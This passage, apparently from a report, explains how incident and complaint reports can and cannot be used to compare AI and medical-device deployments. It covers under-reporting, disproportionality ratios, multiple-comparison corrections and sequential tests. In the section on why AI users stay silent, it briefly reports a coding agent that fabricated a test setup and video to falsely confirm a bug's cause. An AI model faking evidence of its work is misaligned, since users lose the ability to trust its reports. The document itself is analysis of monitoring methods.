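Dividing the number of reports by exposure gives a reporting rate, but that rate still depends on both how often the system fails and how often people report the failures. Suppose hospitals A and B each use the same system on 100,000 patients, and it fails for 2% of them, or 2,000 patients, at each hospital. If staff at A report 20% of failures and staff at B report 5%, A sends 400 reports and B sends 100, so the system looks four times as bad at A even though it fails equally often at both.

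Nobody looking at the reports would know the 20% and the 5%. An analyst may still be able to say how far apart they could plausibly be. Let *p* be the true problem rate at each site, *q* the reporting probability and *R* the ratio of the two reporting rates. Then

*R* = (*p*A / *p*B) × (*q*A / *q*B)

If the reporting probabilities differ by at most a factor *k*, the true ratio of problem rates lies between *R*/*k* and *R* × *k*. So *R* indicates a real difference only when it exceeds *k*. With *k* = 4, the fourfold gap above is compatible with the systems failing equally often, and also with A's system failing 16 times as often. A tenfold gap would mean that A's system fails at least 2.5 times as often. If the relative patient numbers could also be wrong by a factor of two, *R* has to exceed 8. These bounds don't account for chance, which matters a great deal when reports are few.

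Hospitals can also report problems at the same rate when their systems fail at different rates. If A's system fails for 0.5% of patients and B's for 2%, and each hospital's reporting habits stay as before, each sends 100 reports.

The right value of *k* depends on the comparison. It might be 1.5 for comparing one ward in the month before an update with the same ward in the month after, since the same nurses file the reports, and 10 or more for comparing hospitals in two countries.

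### How much goes unreported

Drug safety has the most estimates of under-reporting. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared voluntary reports with reactions found by other means. In the median estimate, 94% of reactions went unreported. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, so the probability of reporting varied ninefold, from 2% to 18%. Some of that variation comes from differences between the drugs and methods in the studies, so two similar hospitals probably differ by less. But it suggests that assuming *k* = 2 without evidence is optimistic. In the hospital studies that separated out serious or severe reactions, the median was still about 95% unreported.

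For medical devices, the best-known figure comes from a 1986 study by the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The office found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were even less likely to reach it. Hospitals had no federal duty to report at the time, so the figure is a poor guide to today's reporting probability.

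Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024), in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, give three reasons why problems go unreported: staff fail to connect an event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work in places where nobody reports. They expected reporting of AI's indirect harms to be particularly poor, but they wrote this in a research plan and had not measured it. For example, a program might wrongly rank a scan as low priority, so that a doctor reads it a day late. The patient's records would show the delay but nothing that looked like a device failure.

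The reasons failures go unreported matter for comparisons because their effects multiply. Somebody has to notice a failure, attribute it to the system and report it. If people notice half of failures, attribute 40% of those to the system and report 10% of the failures they attribute to it, they report 2% of all failures. A hospital that does twice as well at every step reports 16% of its failures, eight times the share, without being unusual at any one step.

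Manufacturers can also fail to pass on what they know. In the *BMJ* study of device reports, nearly three in ten were late or had no usable date. Until a late report arrives, it has the same effect as a lower reporting probability, so a product whose maker files promptly will look worse than an equally faulty rival until the rival's reports come in. For years, the carmaker that left about 1,700 claims of death and injury out of its early warning data would have looked safer than it was.

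### Power morcellators

A power morcellator cuts tissue into small pieces so that a surgeon can remove a uterus or fibroids (usually harmless growths in the uterus) through small incisions. If the tissue contains an undiagnosed cancer, the tool can scatter it through the abdomen. Surgeons in the US had used morcellators since the 1990s, and doctors had described the danger in medical journals. But the FDA received no reports of the problem until December 2013, according to a 2017 review by the same congressional auditor, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office.

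That was after Amy Reed, an anesthesiologist in Boston, learned that she had a cancer that morcellation had probably spread. She and her husband, the surgeon Hooman Noorchashm, campaigned publicly, and newspapers covered the story. In April 2014 the FDA discouraged surgeons from using the device for fibroids. By September 2016 the agency had received well over 200 reports of cancer after morcellation.

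The FDA estimated in 2014 that about 1 in 350 women who had surgery for fibroids, or about 140 in every 50,000, had an unsuspected sarcoma, a type of cancer. Later estimates varied, and some were much lower. The device also would not have changed the outcome for every woman with a hidden cancer. Even so, there must have been cases during the two decades without a report.

The lack of reports is easy to explain. The morcellator worked as designed, so nothing looked like a malfunction. An oncologist who had not been in the operating room might find the cancer months later, and cancers often spread on their own.

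Reports about morcellators rose sharply in 2014, even though surgeons were starting to abandon them, because publicity had raised the probability of reporting a problem from almost nothing. Such stimulated reporting is usually treated as a distortion, and it does distort comparisons between years, but in this case it brought the FDA its first reports of a real danger. A rise in reports after publicity is poor evidence that a product has become more dangerous, and it provides very little evidence about whether the product was safe before.

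### Estimating the reporting probability

Silence is hard to measure because a place with no reports may have no problems or no reporters. *Quantifying Spatial Under-Reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2024) addresses this by using repeat calls to 311, New York City's number for non-emergency complaints. Once someone reports a fallen tree, the city knows that the problem exists until a crew deals with it. Any further reports of the same tree during that time show how readily people in that neighborhood report problems. Dividing the number of repeat reports by the total time that problems stayed open gives a reporting rate. The first report is excluded because nobody knows how long the tree had been lying there.

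Suppose 100 fallen trees in one neighborhood each stay in the street for 10 days after the first report, and residents file a total of 200 repeat reports about them. That is 0.2 reports per tree per day. In another neighborhood, residents file 50 repeat reports about the same number of trees over the same period, or 0.05 per tree per day. If reports arrive at random at a steady rate λ, the chance that a problem lasting *D* days gets at least one report is 1 − *e*^(−λ*D*). For a problem that lasts 10 days, this is 86% in the first neighborhood and 39% in the second.

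The researchers used more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and over 900,000 to agencies in Chicago. After they adjusted for the type and seriousness of the problem, some neighborhoods still reported three times as quickly as others. In New York, people in denser, richer, whiter and better-educated areas reported faster. A city that sent crews wherever reports were most frequent would therefore neglect neighborhoods that report less.

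The method should work for AI faults that many people encounter at once, such as a bad system prompt, if someone can tell which reports concern the same fault. When one person receives a wrong answer in a private conversation, nobody else can report it.

Capture-recapture, which ecologists developed to count animals, needs two separate lists instead of repeated reports. If one list contains *n*₁ incidents, the other *n*₂, and *m* appear on both, the estimated total is

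*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

NHTSA's closing figures on unexpected braking in Teslas include 1,182 incidents from owners' complaints to the agency and 25,731 from Tesla's data. The total without duplicates was 25,900, so 1,013 incidents were on both lists. The formula gives a rough estimate of 30,000 incidents in all, of which about 4,100 are on neither list.

The real total is probably higher. The formula assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other incident to be on the second list, but a driver angry enough to write to the government may well have complained to Tesla too. That would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Drivers who ignored a brief slowdown are probably missing from both lists. Matching reports is much easier for cars, which have a VIN, than for chatbot conversations. Someone who posts a bad answer on social media and also clicks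 a feedback button usually leaves no way for an outsider to connect the two.

The most direct way to estimate the reporting probability is to audit a random sample of sessions. If experts check 1,000 sessions, find 40 failures and learn that people had reported two of them, the reporting probability is about 5%. But with so few failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 17%, so the audit could hardly distinguish this site from one where people report failures three times as often. An audit also needs access to private conversations or medical records, and experts who can recognize failures.

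An audit large enough to precisely estimate the probability that a failure is reported also measures the failure rate itself, which is what the report counts were meant to estimate. Occasional audits are still worthwhile because they help interpret reports received between audits. A hospital chain, for example, could audit two of its sites once a year and use the results to interpret its weekly reports, as long as reporting habits don't change in between.

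### Why AI users stay silent

Users often can't tell that an answer is wrong. *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island* describes a programmer who asked Codex to find the change that introduced a bug. After several wrong guesses, the agent named a plausible change and said that a test confirmed it. Asked for proof, it produced a video in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. The programmer felt uneasy, tried to reproduce the bug by hand and discovered that the agent had built an artificial setup to fake the result. A less suspicious user would have accepted the video and had nothing to report.

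Comparing report counts can make the most careful deployment look like the worst. Suppose two law firms each receive 1,000 invented citations from the same research tool. Clerks at one firm check every citation and catch 60% of the invented ones, while busy partners at the other catch 10%. If people at both firms report a tenth of what they catch, the careful firm files 60 reports and the careless one files 10. A regulator comparing those counts would investigate the careful firm, even though the careless one misses more invented citations.

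Users also see only their own deployment. In September 2026, some people complained that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less capable. In *My First Week With GPT-6 Astra*, written during the same period, the software developer Schmalbach (2026) called its work good and had no complaints about quality. Some of the faults that OpenAI confirmed that week affected only part of its traffic, so the complaints and Schmalbach's account could both be accurate, as with Claude's routing fault.

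People often don't watch their agents work. Schmalbach was on vacation, spent about an hour a day giving instructions and left Codex to run. Some tasks that the older GPT-5.5 might have returned in 30 minutes took Astra 12 or 24 hours. A supervisor who comes back the next morning sees the finished work but probably doesn't notice that the agent deleted and restored a file overnight.

Long runs also make exposure harder to define. If Astra fails once in every 50 hours of work and GPT-5.5 once in every 10, Astra is five times as reliable by the hour. Count by session, with 24 hours for Astra and half an hour for GPT-5.5, and Astra has nearly ten times as many failures. Neither denominator is wrong, but a comparison that switches between them would be. (Schmalbach did go back to GPT-5.5, because Astra had used up the allowance on two $200 subscriptions. Anyone who counted people leaving the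 product as a sign of bad answers would have misread that decision.)

Some users don't report problems because they blame themselves. Many developers give agents "skills", stored instructions that the agent loads for particular kinds of task. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advised developers to revise their skills and prompts for the new model. This was sensible advice, but a developer who had read it and then got poor results might well rewrite their instructions instead of sending a complaint. The developer could even be partly right, since one of the faults OpenAI later confirmed involved skills written for older models.

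### What companies disclose

Companies that build or use AI know about problems that individual users miss, but they disclose few of them voluntarily. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that developers and users both report too few incidents.

Publicly traded US companies must tell investors about significant risks, but their annual filings often give little detail about AI. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) searched over 30,000 filings from more than 7,000 companies and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though many of these passages were generic. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, likewise describe such disclosures as high-level and short on technical detail.

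A 2026 study of 307 AI incidents could identify only four of them, or 1.3%, in company filings. Filings are for events that matter to investors, and a chatbot that gives a few hundred customers the wrong refund policy won't move a large bank's share price, so the figure doesn't prove that companies hid the other 303. But a lack of incidents in a company's filings is almost no evidence that its systems work. Even a disclosed incident would rarely come with the version, site and number of users needed for a comparison.

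### Complaints after a launch

When users stay silent, analysts miss faults. After a new model launches, analysts may instead see faults that don't exist, because complaints increase whether or not anything is broken. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article that a Chinese technology outlet posted on the news site Ifeng (凤凰网), says that such complaints appear to some degree within days of every new model's release. If that is right, the appearance of complaints soon after a launch is very weak evidence of a fault.

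To see how little, suppose that one launch in five has a serious fault, and that complaints surge after 95% of the faulty launches and 80% of the sound ones. After a surge, the probability of a fault is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.80) ≈ 23%

The surge has raised it by only three percentage points. The numbers are invented, but any alarm that almost always goes off will have the same weakness.

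Complaints can surge for several reasons other than a fault. The simplest is that more people are using the product. On September 9, 2026, a few days after Astra's release, the head of OpenAI's Codex team called demand unprecedented and said the company might pause new Pro subscriptions, according to *OpenAI Codex负责人：Astra热度超预期，若需求持续或暂停Pro新订阅* (新浪网 [Sina], 2026). The spring complaints about Claude also came during rapid growth. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by early April. Revenue is a rough measure of use, but if use had grown in proportion, complaints would have more than tripled with no change in the product.

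Launch claims also raise expectations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced the model as the most intelligent in the world, and people who have read that will complain about mistakes they would have forgiven in last year's model. Early praise tends to come from people showing off their best results, while ordinary use reveals the failures a week later. Once complaints start to circulate, anyone who gets poor results can readily attribute them to a decline in the model. Rivals may also join in. Nolan notes that some of Anthropic's competitors were among those alleging that it had deliberately made Claude worse to save computing power, which Anthropic denied.

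#### Was Astra a false alarm?

The Astra complaints turned out to have something behind them. On September 12, OpenAI's Codex lead said the team had worked with some of the affected users and found three problems, which 新浪网's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) lists:

- Some skills written for earlier models activated too often or stopped the model from checking its own work.
- An optional experiment in how the model manages its context (the text it can draw on at any moment) could make it stop too early or reply to an old message. By a rough estimate, this affected 4,000 to 5,000 users, and OpenAI turned it off.
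- Some of the engines that ran the model had the wrong configuration, which measurably lowered quality for a small part of the traffic. OpenAI removed them.

Complaints match their cause most clearly in the experiment. Replying to an old message is an unusual symptom that users would recognize and remember, and it affected only a specific group. The engines are harder to judge, because OpenAI did not say how much of the traffic they handled or how far quality fell.

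凤凰网 concluded from complaints on forums in China and abroad that Chinese-language users had suffered most and that many had ended up on weaker models, but this remains unconfirmed. None of the three problems involves language or location. The small share of traffic affected could have included many Chinese users by chance, and anyone who bought access through a reseller might have received a cheaper model without OpenAI's involvement. A real difference in routing is also possible. Forum complaints cannot settle this without a count of how many Chinese and English speakers were using Astra and a measure of how readily each group complains. An update on September 15 helped some users but did not end the complaints.

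*GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, by Editor J, describes two more launches, both in the spring of 2026, that led to complaints and then admissions, like Astra's. The site that published it is obscure, and its account of GPT-5.5 needs to be checked against OpenAI's own statements.

| Launch | What the company later confirmed | What that does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex, September 2025 | Several small faults and no single large one | How much of the decline came from users' changing habits |
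| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | An instruction that limited the length of the model's text | Why a 3% drop on one test would cause so much anger |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Two bugs in Codex over 48 hours in mid-May | Complaints from before those 48 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Old skills, a context experiment and misconfigured engines | The claim that Chinese speakers received weaker models |

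The complaints were confirmed in all four cases, but this doesn't show that launch complaints are nearly always right, because the cases are not a fair sample. Companies write about complaints when they have found something to fix. When users complain and engineers find nothing, the company usually doesn't announce it, so nobody can count the false alarms.

A confirmed fault may also have little to do with the complaints that prompted the search. A service that changes several times a week and runs on thousands of machines probably has something wrong on any given day, and engineers who look hard enough will find it. To explain the complaints, a fault has to match their timing, their symptoms and the people affected. The two GPT-5.5 bugs could explain two days of complaints in May but none from April.

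## How can a real difference be told from noise?

Suppose several hospitals use the same AI tool to listen to appointments and draft the doctor's notes. Over six months, hospital A sends the developer 60 reports of problems, and 12 of them say the tool left out a dose of medication. The other hospitals together send 600 reports, and 30 of them say the same. The developer has to decide whether something is wrong at hospital A or whether 12 such reports could easily be due to chance.

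### Comparing shares of reports

Drug regulators have this problem constantly, because they receive reports of side effects without knowing how many people took each drug. They use disproportionality analysis, which compares how large a share of one product's reports concerns a given problem with the same share for other products. It works the same way for hospitals:

| | Dropped dose | Any other problem | Total |
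|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Other hospitals | 30 | 570 | 600 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = (12/60) / (30/600) = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4.0

Dropped doses make up four times as large a share of the reports at A as elsewhere. A few reports more or fewer would change this figure, so it needs an interval. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is

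√(1/12 − 1/60 + 1/30 − 1/600) ≈ 0.314

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.615, and *e*^0.615 is about 1.85. Dividing and multiplying 4.0 by 1.85 gives a 95% interval of about 2.2 to 7.4. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 12 reports at A. Even with unlimited reports from the other hospitals, the interval would run from 2.4 to 6.6.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (12/48) / (30/570) = 4.75

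Its interval runs from 2.3 to 9.9. The two measures are nearly equal when the problem makes up a small share of reports everywhere, and they differ more as that share grows.

Analysts commonly count a PRR as a signal if it is at least 2, rests on at least three reports and has a chi-square statistic of at least 4 (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*). The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce. Hospital A's is 18.2, well above the threshold. These thresholds are only conventions. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders*, for example, required a PRR of 3.

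The method is useful for comparing deployments because it cancels out differences in general reporting habits. If A's staff report every kind of problem twice as readily as staff elsewhere, A sends twice as many reports, but the share about dropped doses stays the same. However, if A has just trained its staff in medication safety, they will report dropped doses more readily than other problems, and that difference won't cancel out.

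### Small counts

A small clinic that sends five reports, one of them about a dropped dose, also has a PRR of 4. But if 5% of all reports concern dropped doses, an ordinary clinic with five reports has a 23% chance of sending at least one. Among 100 such clinics, about 23 would have a PRR at least as high as hospital A's by chance.

Bayesian methods deal with this by starting from the assumption that a deployment is ordinary and moving away from it only as evidence accumulates. The information component (IC) compares the number of reports observed with the number expected:

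IC = log₂((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5))

An IC of 0 means that reports are as frequent as expected, 1 means twice as frequent, and 2 means four times. Across all the hospitals, 42 of 660 reports mention dropped doses, so the expected number among A's 60 is 60 × 42/660, or 3.8. A has 3.1 times the expected number, rather than 4 times, because the expected number is calculated from all the reports, including A's own. Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected numbers lowers A's ratio from 3.1 to 2.9, and lowers the clinic's, where the expected number is 0.25, from 4.0 to 2.0.

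*Signals of interstitial lung disease with novel antineoplastic agents in ovarian cancer* gives a formula for the lower limit of the IC. With this formula, Hospital A's IC of 1.53 has a lower limit of 0.55, and the clinic's IC of 1.0 has a lower limit of −2.8. Analysts usually require a lower limit above zero, so only Hospital A's result counts as a signal.

Empirical Bayes methods estimate from the database how much to shrink the ratios. In a simplified version, the analyst adds some number *k*, instead of 0.5, to both counts. *k* should be large if nearly all hospitals in the database have ratios close to 1, because an extreme ratio is then probably luck, and small if hospitals really differ a lot. With *k* = 2, the clinic's ratio falls to 1.3 and hospital A's to 2.4.

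The best-known method of this kind, the Multi-item Gamma-Poisson Shrinker, uses a more elaborate version of the same idea. It usually applies a strict threshold, requiring the lower end of a 90% interval to reach 2. Hospital A would probably not meet it, because the lower end is only about 1.7 even with *k* at 0.5.

Shrinkage therefore misses some real problems. *Pharmacovigilance study of GLP-1 receptor agonists for metabolic and nutritional adverse events* notes that the Bayesian measures are less sensitive than the PRR and ROR and detect fewer signals. A regulator that watches thousands of products may accept this to avoid chasing false alarms, but a developer with one tool and 20 customers can check a possible problem by telephoning hospital A.

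### What the ratio leaves out

Suppose hospital A had started with an ordinary share of reports about dropped doses, 3 out of 60. An update then makes every kind of problem twice as common there, so the hospital now sends 120 reports, 6 of them about dropped doses. The share is still 5%, so the PRR is still 1, even though problems are twice as common. Disproportionality analysis can detect a change in the mix of problems, but not a change that affects all of them in the same proportion.

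The ratio can also rise when nothing has got worse. For example, A might send 240 reports, 12 of them about dropped doses and most of the others about layout. If the developer fixes the layout and the total falls to 60, the PRR goes from 1 to 4 even though no more doses are being dropped than before.

Reports from elsewhere can also hide a problem at A. If newspapers cover dropped doses at hospital B and its staff send 100 more reports about them, the share of reports outside A that are about dropped doses rises from 5% to 18.6%, and A's PRR falls from 4.0 to 1.08. Drug researchers call this masking. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis without the reports suspected of causing it.

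The choice of comparison group matters for a similar reason. Comparing a cancer hospital only with other cancer hospitals can hide a fault, although it seems fairer because their patients have similarly complicated prescriptions. If the tool gets those prescriptions wrong, all the cancer hospitals have the fault and the ratio between them is close to 1. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the same difficulty with cancer drugs that damage the heart. They prefer to start with all the reports and use narrower comparisons as extra checks.

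They also complain that researchers often present these ratios as if they measured risk. Studies comparing disproportionality measures with relative risks from better data found only weak to moderate correlations. A hospital with a PRR of 4 therefore doesn't necessarily have a worse problem than one with a PRR of 3, and neither figure measures how often the tool drops a dose.

#### Adding exposure

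Measuring overall rates requires exposure data. If the tool recorded 20,000 appointments at A and 400,000 at the other hospitals, the rates are:

| | Reports per 1,000 appointments | Dropped-dose reports per 1,000 appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Other hospitals | 1.5 | 0.075 |
| Ratio | 2 | 8 |

The ratio for dropped doses (8) is the PRR (4) multiplied by the ratio of overall reporting rates (2). If the tool had recorded 80,000 appointments at A, the overall ratio would be 0.5 and the ratio for dropped doses would be 2, but the PRR would still be 4. Unlike the PRR, these rates can be distorted by differences in how readily people report problems.

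The unit of exposure, such as a note or a consultation, can change how large a difference appears. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes from three AI note-taking products already in use. It found 0.454 verified errors per note for one product, 1.525 for another and 1.937 for the third. But the first product writes two notes per consultation, so it had about 0.91 errors per consultation. Counting this way reduces its advantage over the second product from a factor of 3.4 to 1.7. This is one reason the study does not rank the products.

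Outsiders usually have to estimate exposure, and the errors add up quickly. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods, with an uncertainty factor for each number. Suppose harmful incidents triple from one year to the next while use doubles. Harm per use seems to have risen by half. But if each of the four numbers could be off by a factor of 2 either way, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of more than 60% to a sixfold rise. The same arithmetic applies when comparing two hospitals in the same year.

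Mengesha and colleagues' main example shows how unstable raw counts can be. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news stories, for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, with one case each. For 2025 they found 12 entries, which a language model estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 described individuals, while three summarized many cases, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Summary entries like these probably account for most of the increase. Mengesha and colleagues recommend drawing no conclusion when the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100.

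### Faults that affect a few sessions

A fault that affects few sessions barely moves the overall complaint rate, just as it barely moves the average in a test on live traffic. Suppose users complain about 1 in every 1,000 normal sessions and 10 in every 1,000 faulty ones. If a share *s* of sessions is faulty, the overall rate is 1 + 9*s* complaints per 1,000. With the shares from Claude's routing fault, 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour, that gives:

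| Share of sessions that are faulty | Complaints per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 0.8% | 1.07 |
| 16% | 2.44 |

At 16%, anyone watching the total number of complaints would see that something was wrong. At 0.8%, a service with 100,000 sessions a day would receive 107 complaints instead of 100. Nobody would notice, because chance alone commonly moves a count of 100 up or down by 10. The service would need about 1.7 million sessions before the increase reached three times the usual chance variation. By then, a holiday or a news story might have changed the number of complaints by far more than 7%.

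Grouping the reports by server pool (a set of machines with the same configuration) would expose the fault within a day and show engineers where to look. If all the faulty sessions run on one pool, that pool handles 800 sessions a day and produces 8 complaints, while a normal pool of its size would average 0.8. The probability of getting 8 or more by chance is about two in a million.

The real case would have been somewhat harder, because the servers involved were also meant to handle very long requests, so complaints from misrouted users would have been mixed with reports from people whose requests belonged there. Still, Anthropic writes that it had no clear way to connect the growing complaints with each of its recent changes, and a record of which server pool handled the request behind each complaint would have provided one.

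Grouping helps only if the faulty sessions are concentrated in some of the groups. If they are spread evenly over 50 countries, grouping by country gives 50 rates of about 1.07, each based on fewer complaints than the overall rate. An analyst who doesn't know the cause has to try many groupings, which creates another problem.

### Many comparisons at once

With 200 hospitals and 25 kinds of problem, there are 5,000 ratios to examine. If each test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, chance alone will produce about 250 signals.

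The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable probability of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. For 5,000 comparisons, 5% becomes 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. If hospital A were no different from the others, the probability of 12 or more dropped-dose reports among its 60 would be about 1 in 7,000. That would be strong evidence in a single comparison, but it doesn't meet the threshold for 5,000. If the analyst had decided beforehand to look only at dropped doses, there would be 200 comparisons and the threshold would be 1 in 4,000, which hospital A meets. The analyst has to decide this before seeing the data, because otherwise they can pick whichever problem happens to look worst.

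The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the signals, instead of the probability of having any false alarm. The analyst sorts the 5,000 probabilities from smallest to largest. To keep the expected share of false alarms to 5%, the analyst compares the smallest with a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the second with 2 in 100,000, and so on. Every result up to the last one that falls below its threshold counts as a signal. Hospital A's result would pass if it came 15th or later on the list, so a result like A's is more believable in a database that has many strong signals than in one with none. *Neurological adverse events of ROS1 inhibitors for non-small cell lung cancer* applied this correction to drug reports, but Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug-safety studies, most of which did not adequately deal with multiple testing.

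New data can also show whether a difference is real. Once hospital A has stood out in the first six months of reports, the developer can test that one suspicion on the next six months, without correcting for the other 4,999 comparisons. Researchers studying the Mynx device similarly confirmed its complication rate in later patients. The drawback is that patients at hospital A have to wait another six months for the result.

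### Reports that arrive over time

Few developers would wait six months. They look at reports every week, and repeated looks also produce false alarms. If an analyst applies an ordinary 5% test to a growing set of reports at ten evenly spaced times, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it approaches 100% if the analyst keeps checking indefinitely.

Sequential tests allow someone to check after every report without this penalty. One kind works like a series of bets. Say the tool records 10% of all its appointments at a certain hospital, and the developer will tolerate the hospital's sending up to 15% of the reports. The developer starts with an imaginary $1. Each report from the hospital multiplies the money by 1.425, and each report from anywhere else multiplies it by 0.925. If the hospital's true share is exactly 15%, the average multiplier is

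0.15 × 1.425 + 0.85 × 0.925 = 1

so the developer can't expect to make money. If the true share is lower, the developer can expect to lose it. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville shows that the probability of ever turning $1 into $20 in such a game is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore raise the alarm when the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm no matter how often anyone looks.

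If there is a real problem and the hospital sends 40% of the reports, the money grows by about 10% with each report and typically reaches $20 after about 32 reports. To watch 20 hospitals at once, the developer raises the target for each from $20 to $400, which is the Bonferroni correction again. Reaching $400 takes about 63 reports. Watching 400 hospitals would take about 95, so a twentyfold increase in the number of hospitals adds only about 32 reports.

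A simpler kind of sequential test counts the reports from each hospital and compares the count with a limit that allows for repeated checks. With a correction for 20 hospitals, one version requires 39 of the first 100 reports to come from the same hospital as before to raise the alarm. A single test after 100 reports, with no correction, would require about 22.

### Finding groups with excess harm

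*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds of test and examines whether reports can reveal that a system harms some groups of people more than others. The method flags a group if its share of the reports is more than β times its share of the system's users, where the analyst chooses β.

A group can be overrepresented because its members suffer more harm or because they report more:

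share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is a group's rate of harm divided by the average for all users. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harmful event, also divided by the average. If relative reporting is at most *b*, the relative risk of a flagged group is at least β/*b*. For example, if no group reports more than 1.25 times as readily as the average, a group flagged at β = 1.75 has at least 1.4 times the average risk. This applies the reasoning behind the bound *k* on reporting probabilities at two hospitals to many groups at once.

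A second formula estimates the actual rate of harm in a flagged group instead of the relative risk. Let *t* be how readily harmed members of the group report, and *f* how readily unharmed members report, each as a multiple of the average user's reporting rate. Then

rate of harm ≥ (β − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

With β = 1.5, *f* = 1 and *t* = 2, at least half of the group has suffered harm, which would be alarming for any product. But the result depends heavily on *t*. If harm is rare and most reports are genuine, harmed people will report far more often than the average user. With *t* = 100, the same test shows only that at least 0.5% of the group has suffered harm. The relative-risk version is easier to use to compare deployments because it doesn't require a guess at *t*.

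The method also assumes that the analyst knows each group's share of users and that the reports are independent. If ten people complain because they all read the same post, the test counts their complaints as ten separate pieces of evidence.

#### Vaccine reports

Dai and colleagues first applied their tests to reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination in the US. Later research established that young men have the highest risk. The team divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and fed the reports to the tests in the order they had arrived in 2021, allowing a 10% risk of a false alarm. The table shows how many reports each test needed before it flagged a group:

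| Test | Men 18–29, β = 2 | Men 18–29, β = 3 | Males 12–17, β = 2 | Males 12–17, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 61 (March 23) | 80 (April 5) | 241 (May 8) | 302 (May 15) |
| Counting, strict | 69 (March 28) | 111 (April 20) | 530 (May 30) | 612 (June 6) |
| Counting, approximate | 34 (February 22) | 70 (March 30) | 256 (May 10) | 324 (May 18) |

The approximate test uses a lower limit that is strictly valid only for large numbers of reports, so it is faster but more likely to raise a false alarm early on.

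All the tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, and correcting for 29 groups delayed detection only slightly. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew in hindsight which side effect to look for, whereas someone in February 2021 would have had to watch hundreds. They also had no vaccination figures by age and sex together, so they estimated them by multiplying each age group's share by each sex's share.

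Another difficulty is that a group's share of the population can change during a test. The boys' share of vaccinated people changed abruptly partway through, because US regulators authorized the vaccine for children aged 12 to 15 only around May 10. Similarly, a new version of an AI system might go to 5% of users one week and 50% the next. Dai and colleagues say that variants of the tests can handle changing shares, but someone has to supply the current figures.

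#### Mortgage applications

The mortgage data were a harder test. Dai and colleagues used 2019 records of about 183,000 applicants to three large US lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted an applicant as harmed if a lender refused them a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. (Lenders consider other things too, so such a refusal doesn't prove discrimination.) Nobody had filed reports, so the team simulated three patterns of reporting. In the most helpful pattern, 90% of refused applicants with healthy finances complained, compared with 10% of those in the worst financial condition. The least helpful pattern reversed these percentages. In the third, every refused applicant complained.

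The table gives the average number of reports the betting test needed to flag its first group, with that group's true relative risk in brackets:

| β | Mostly harmed applicants complain | Everyone refused complains | Mostly unharmed applicants complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
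| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The flagged groups did have a higher risk, even when most complaints came from people who had not suffered the harm in question. But making β slightly stricter, from 1.2 to 1.8, required between 11 and 26 times as many reports. The team suggests starting with a low β and raising it, which is statistically valid with these tests.

The approximate counting test did badly in one simulation, where β was 1.6 and complaints came mostly from unharmed applicants. It raised its first alarm after an average of only 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of just 1.05. The group most inclined to complain had 2.7 times the average number of reports per harmful event. This lowers the guaranteed relative risk to 1.6/2.7, or about 0.6, which is below 1 and so does not establish excess harm. The betting test flagged groups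 with much higher risks under the same conditions, but no theorem ensures that it would do so with other data.

#### Deployments as groups

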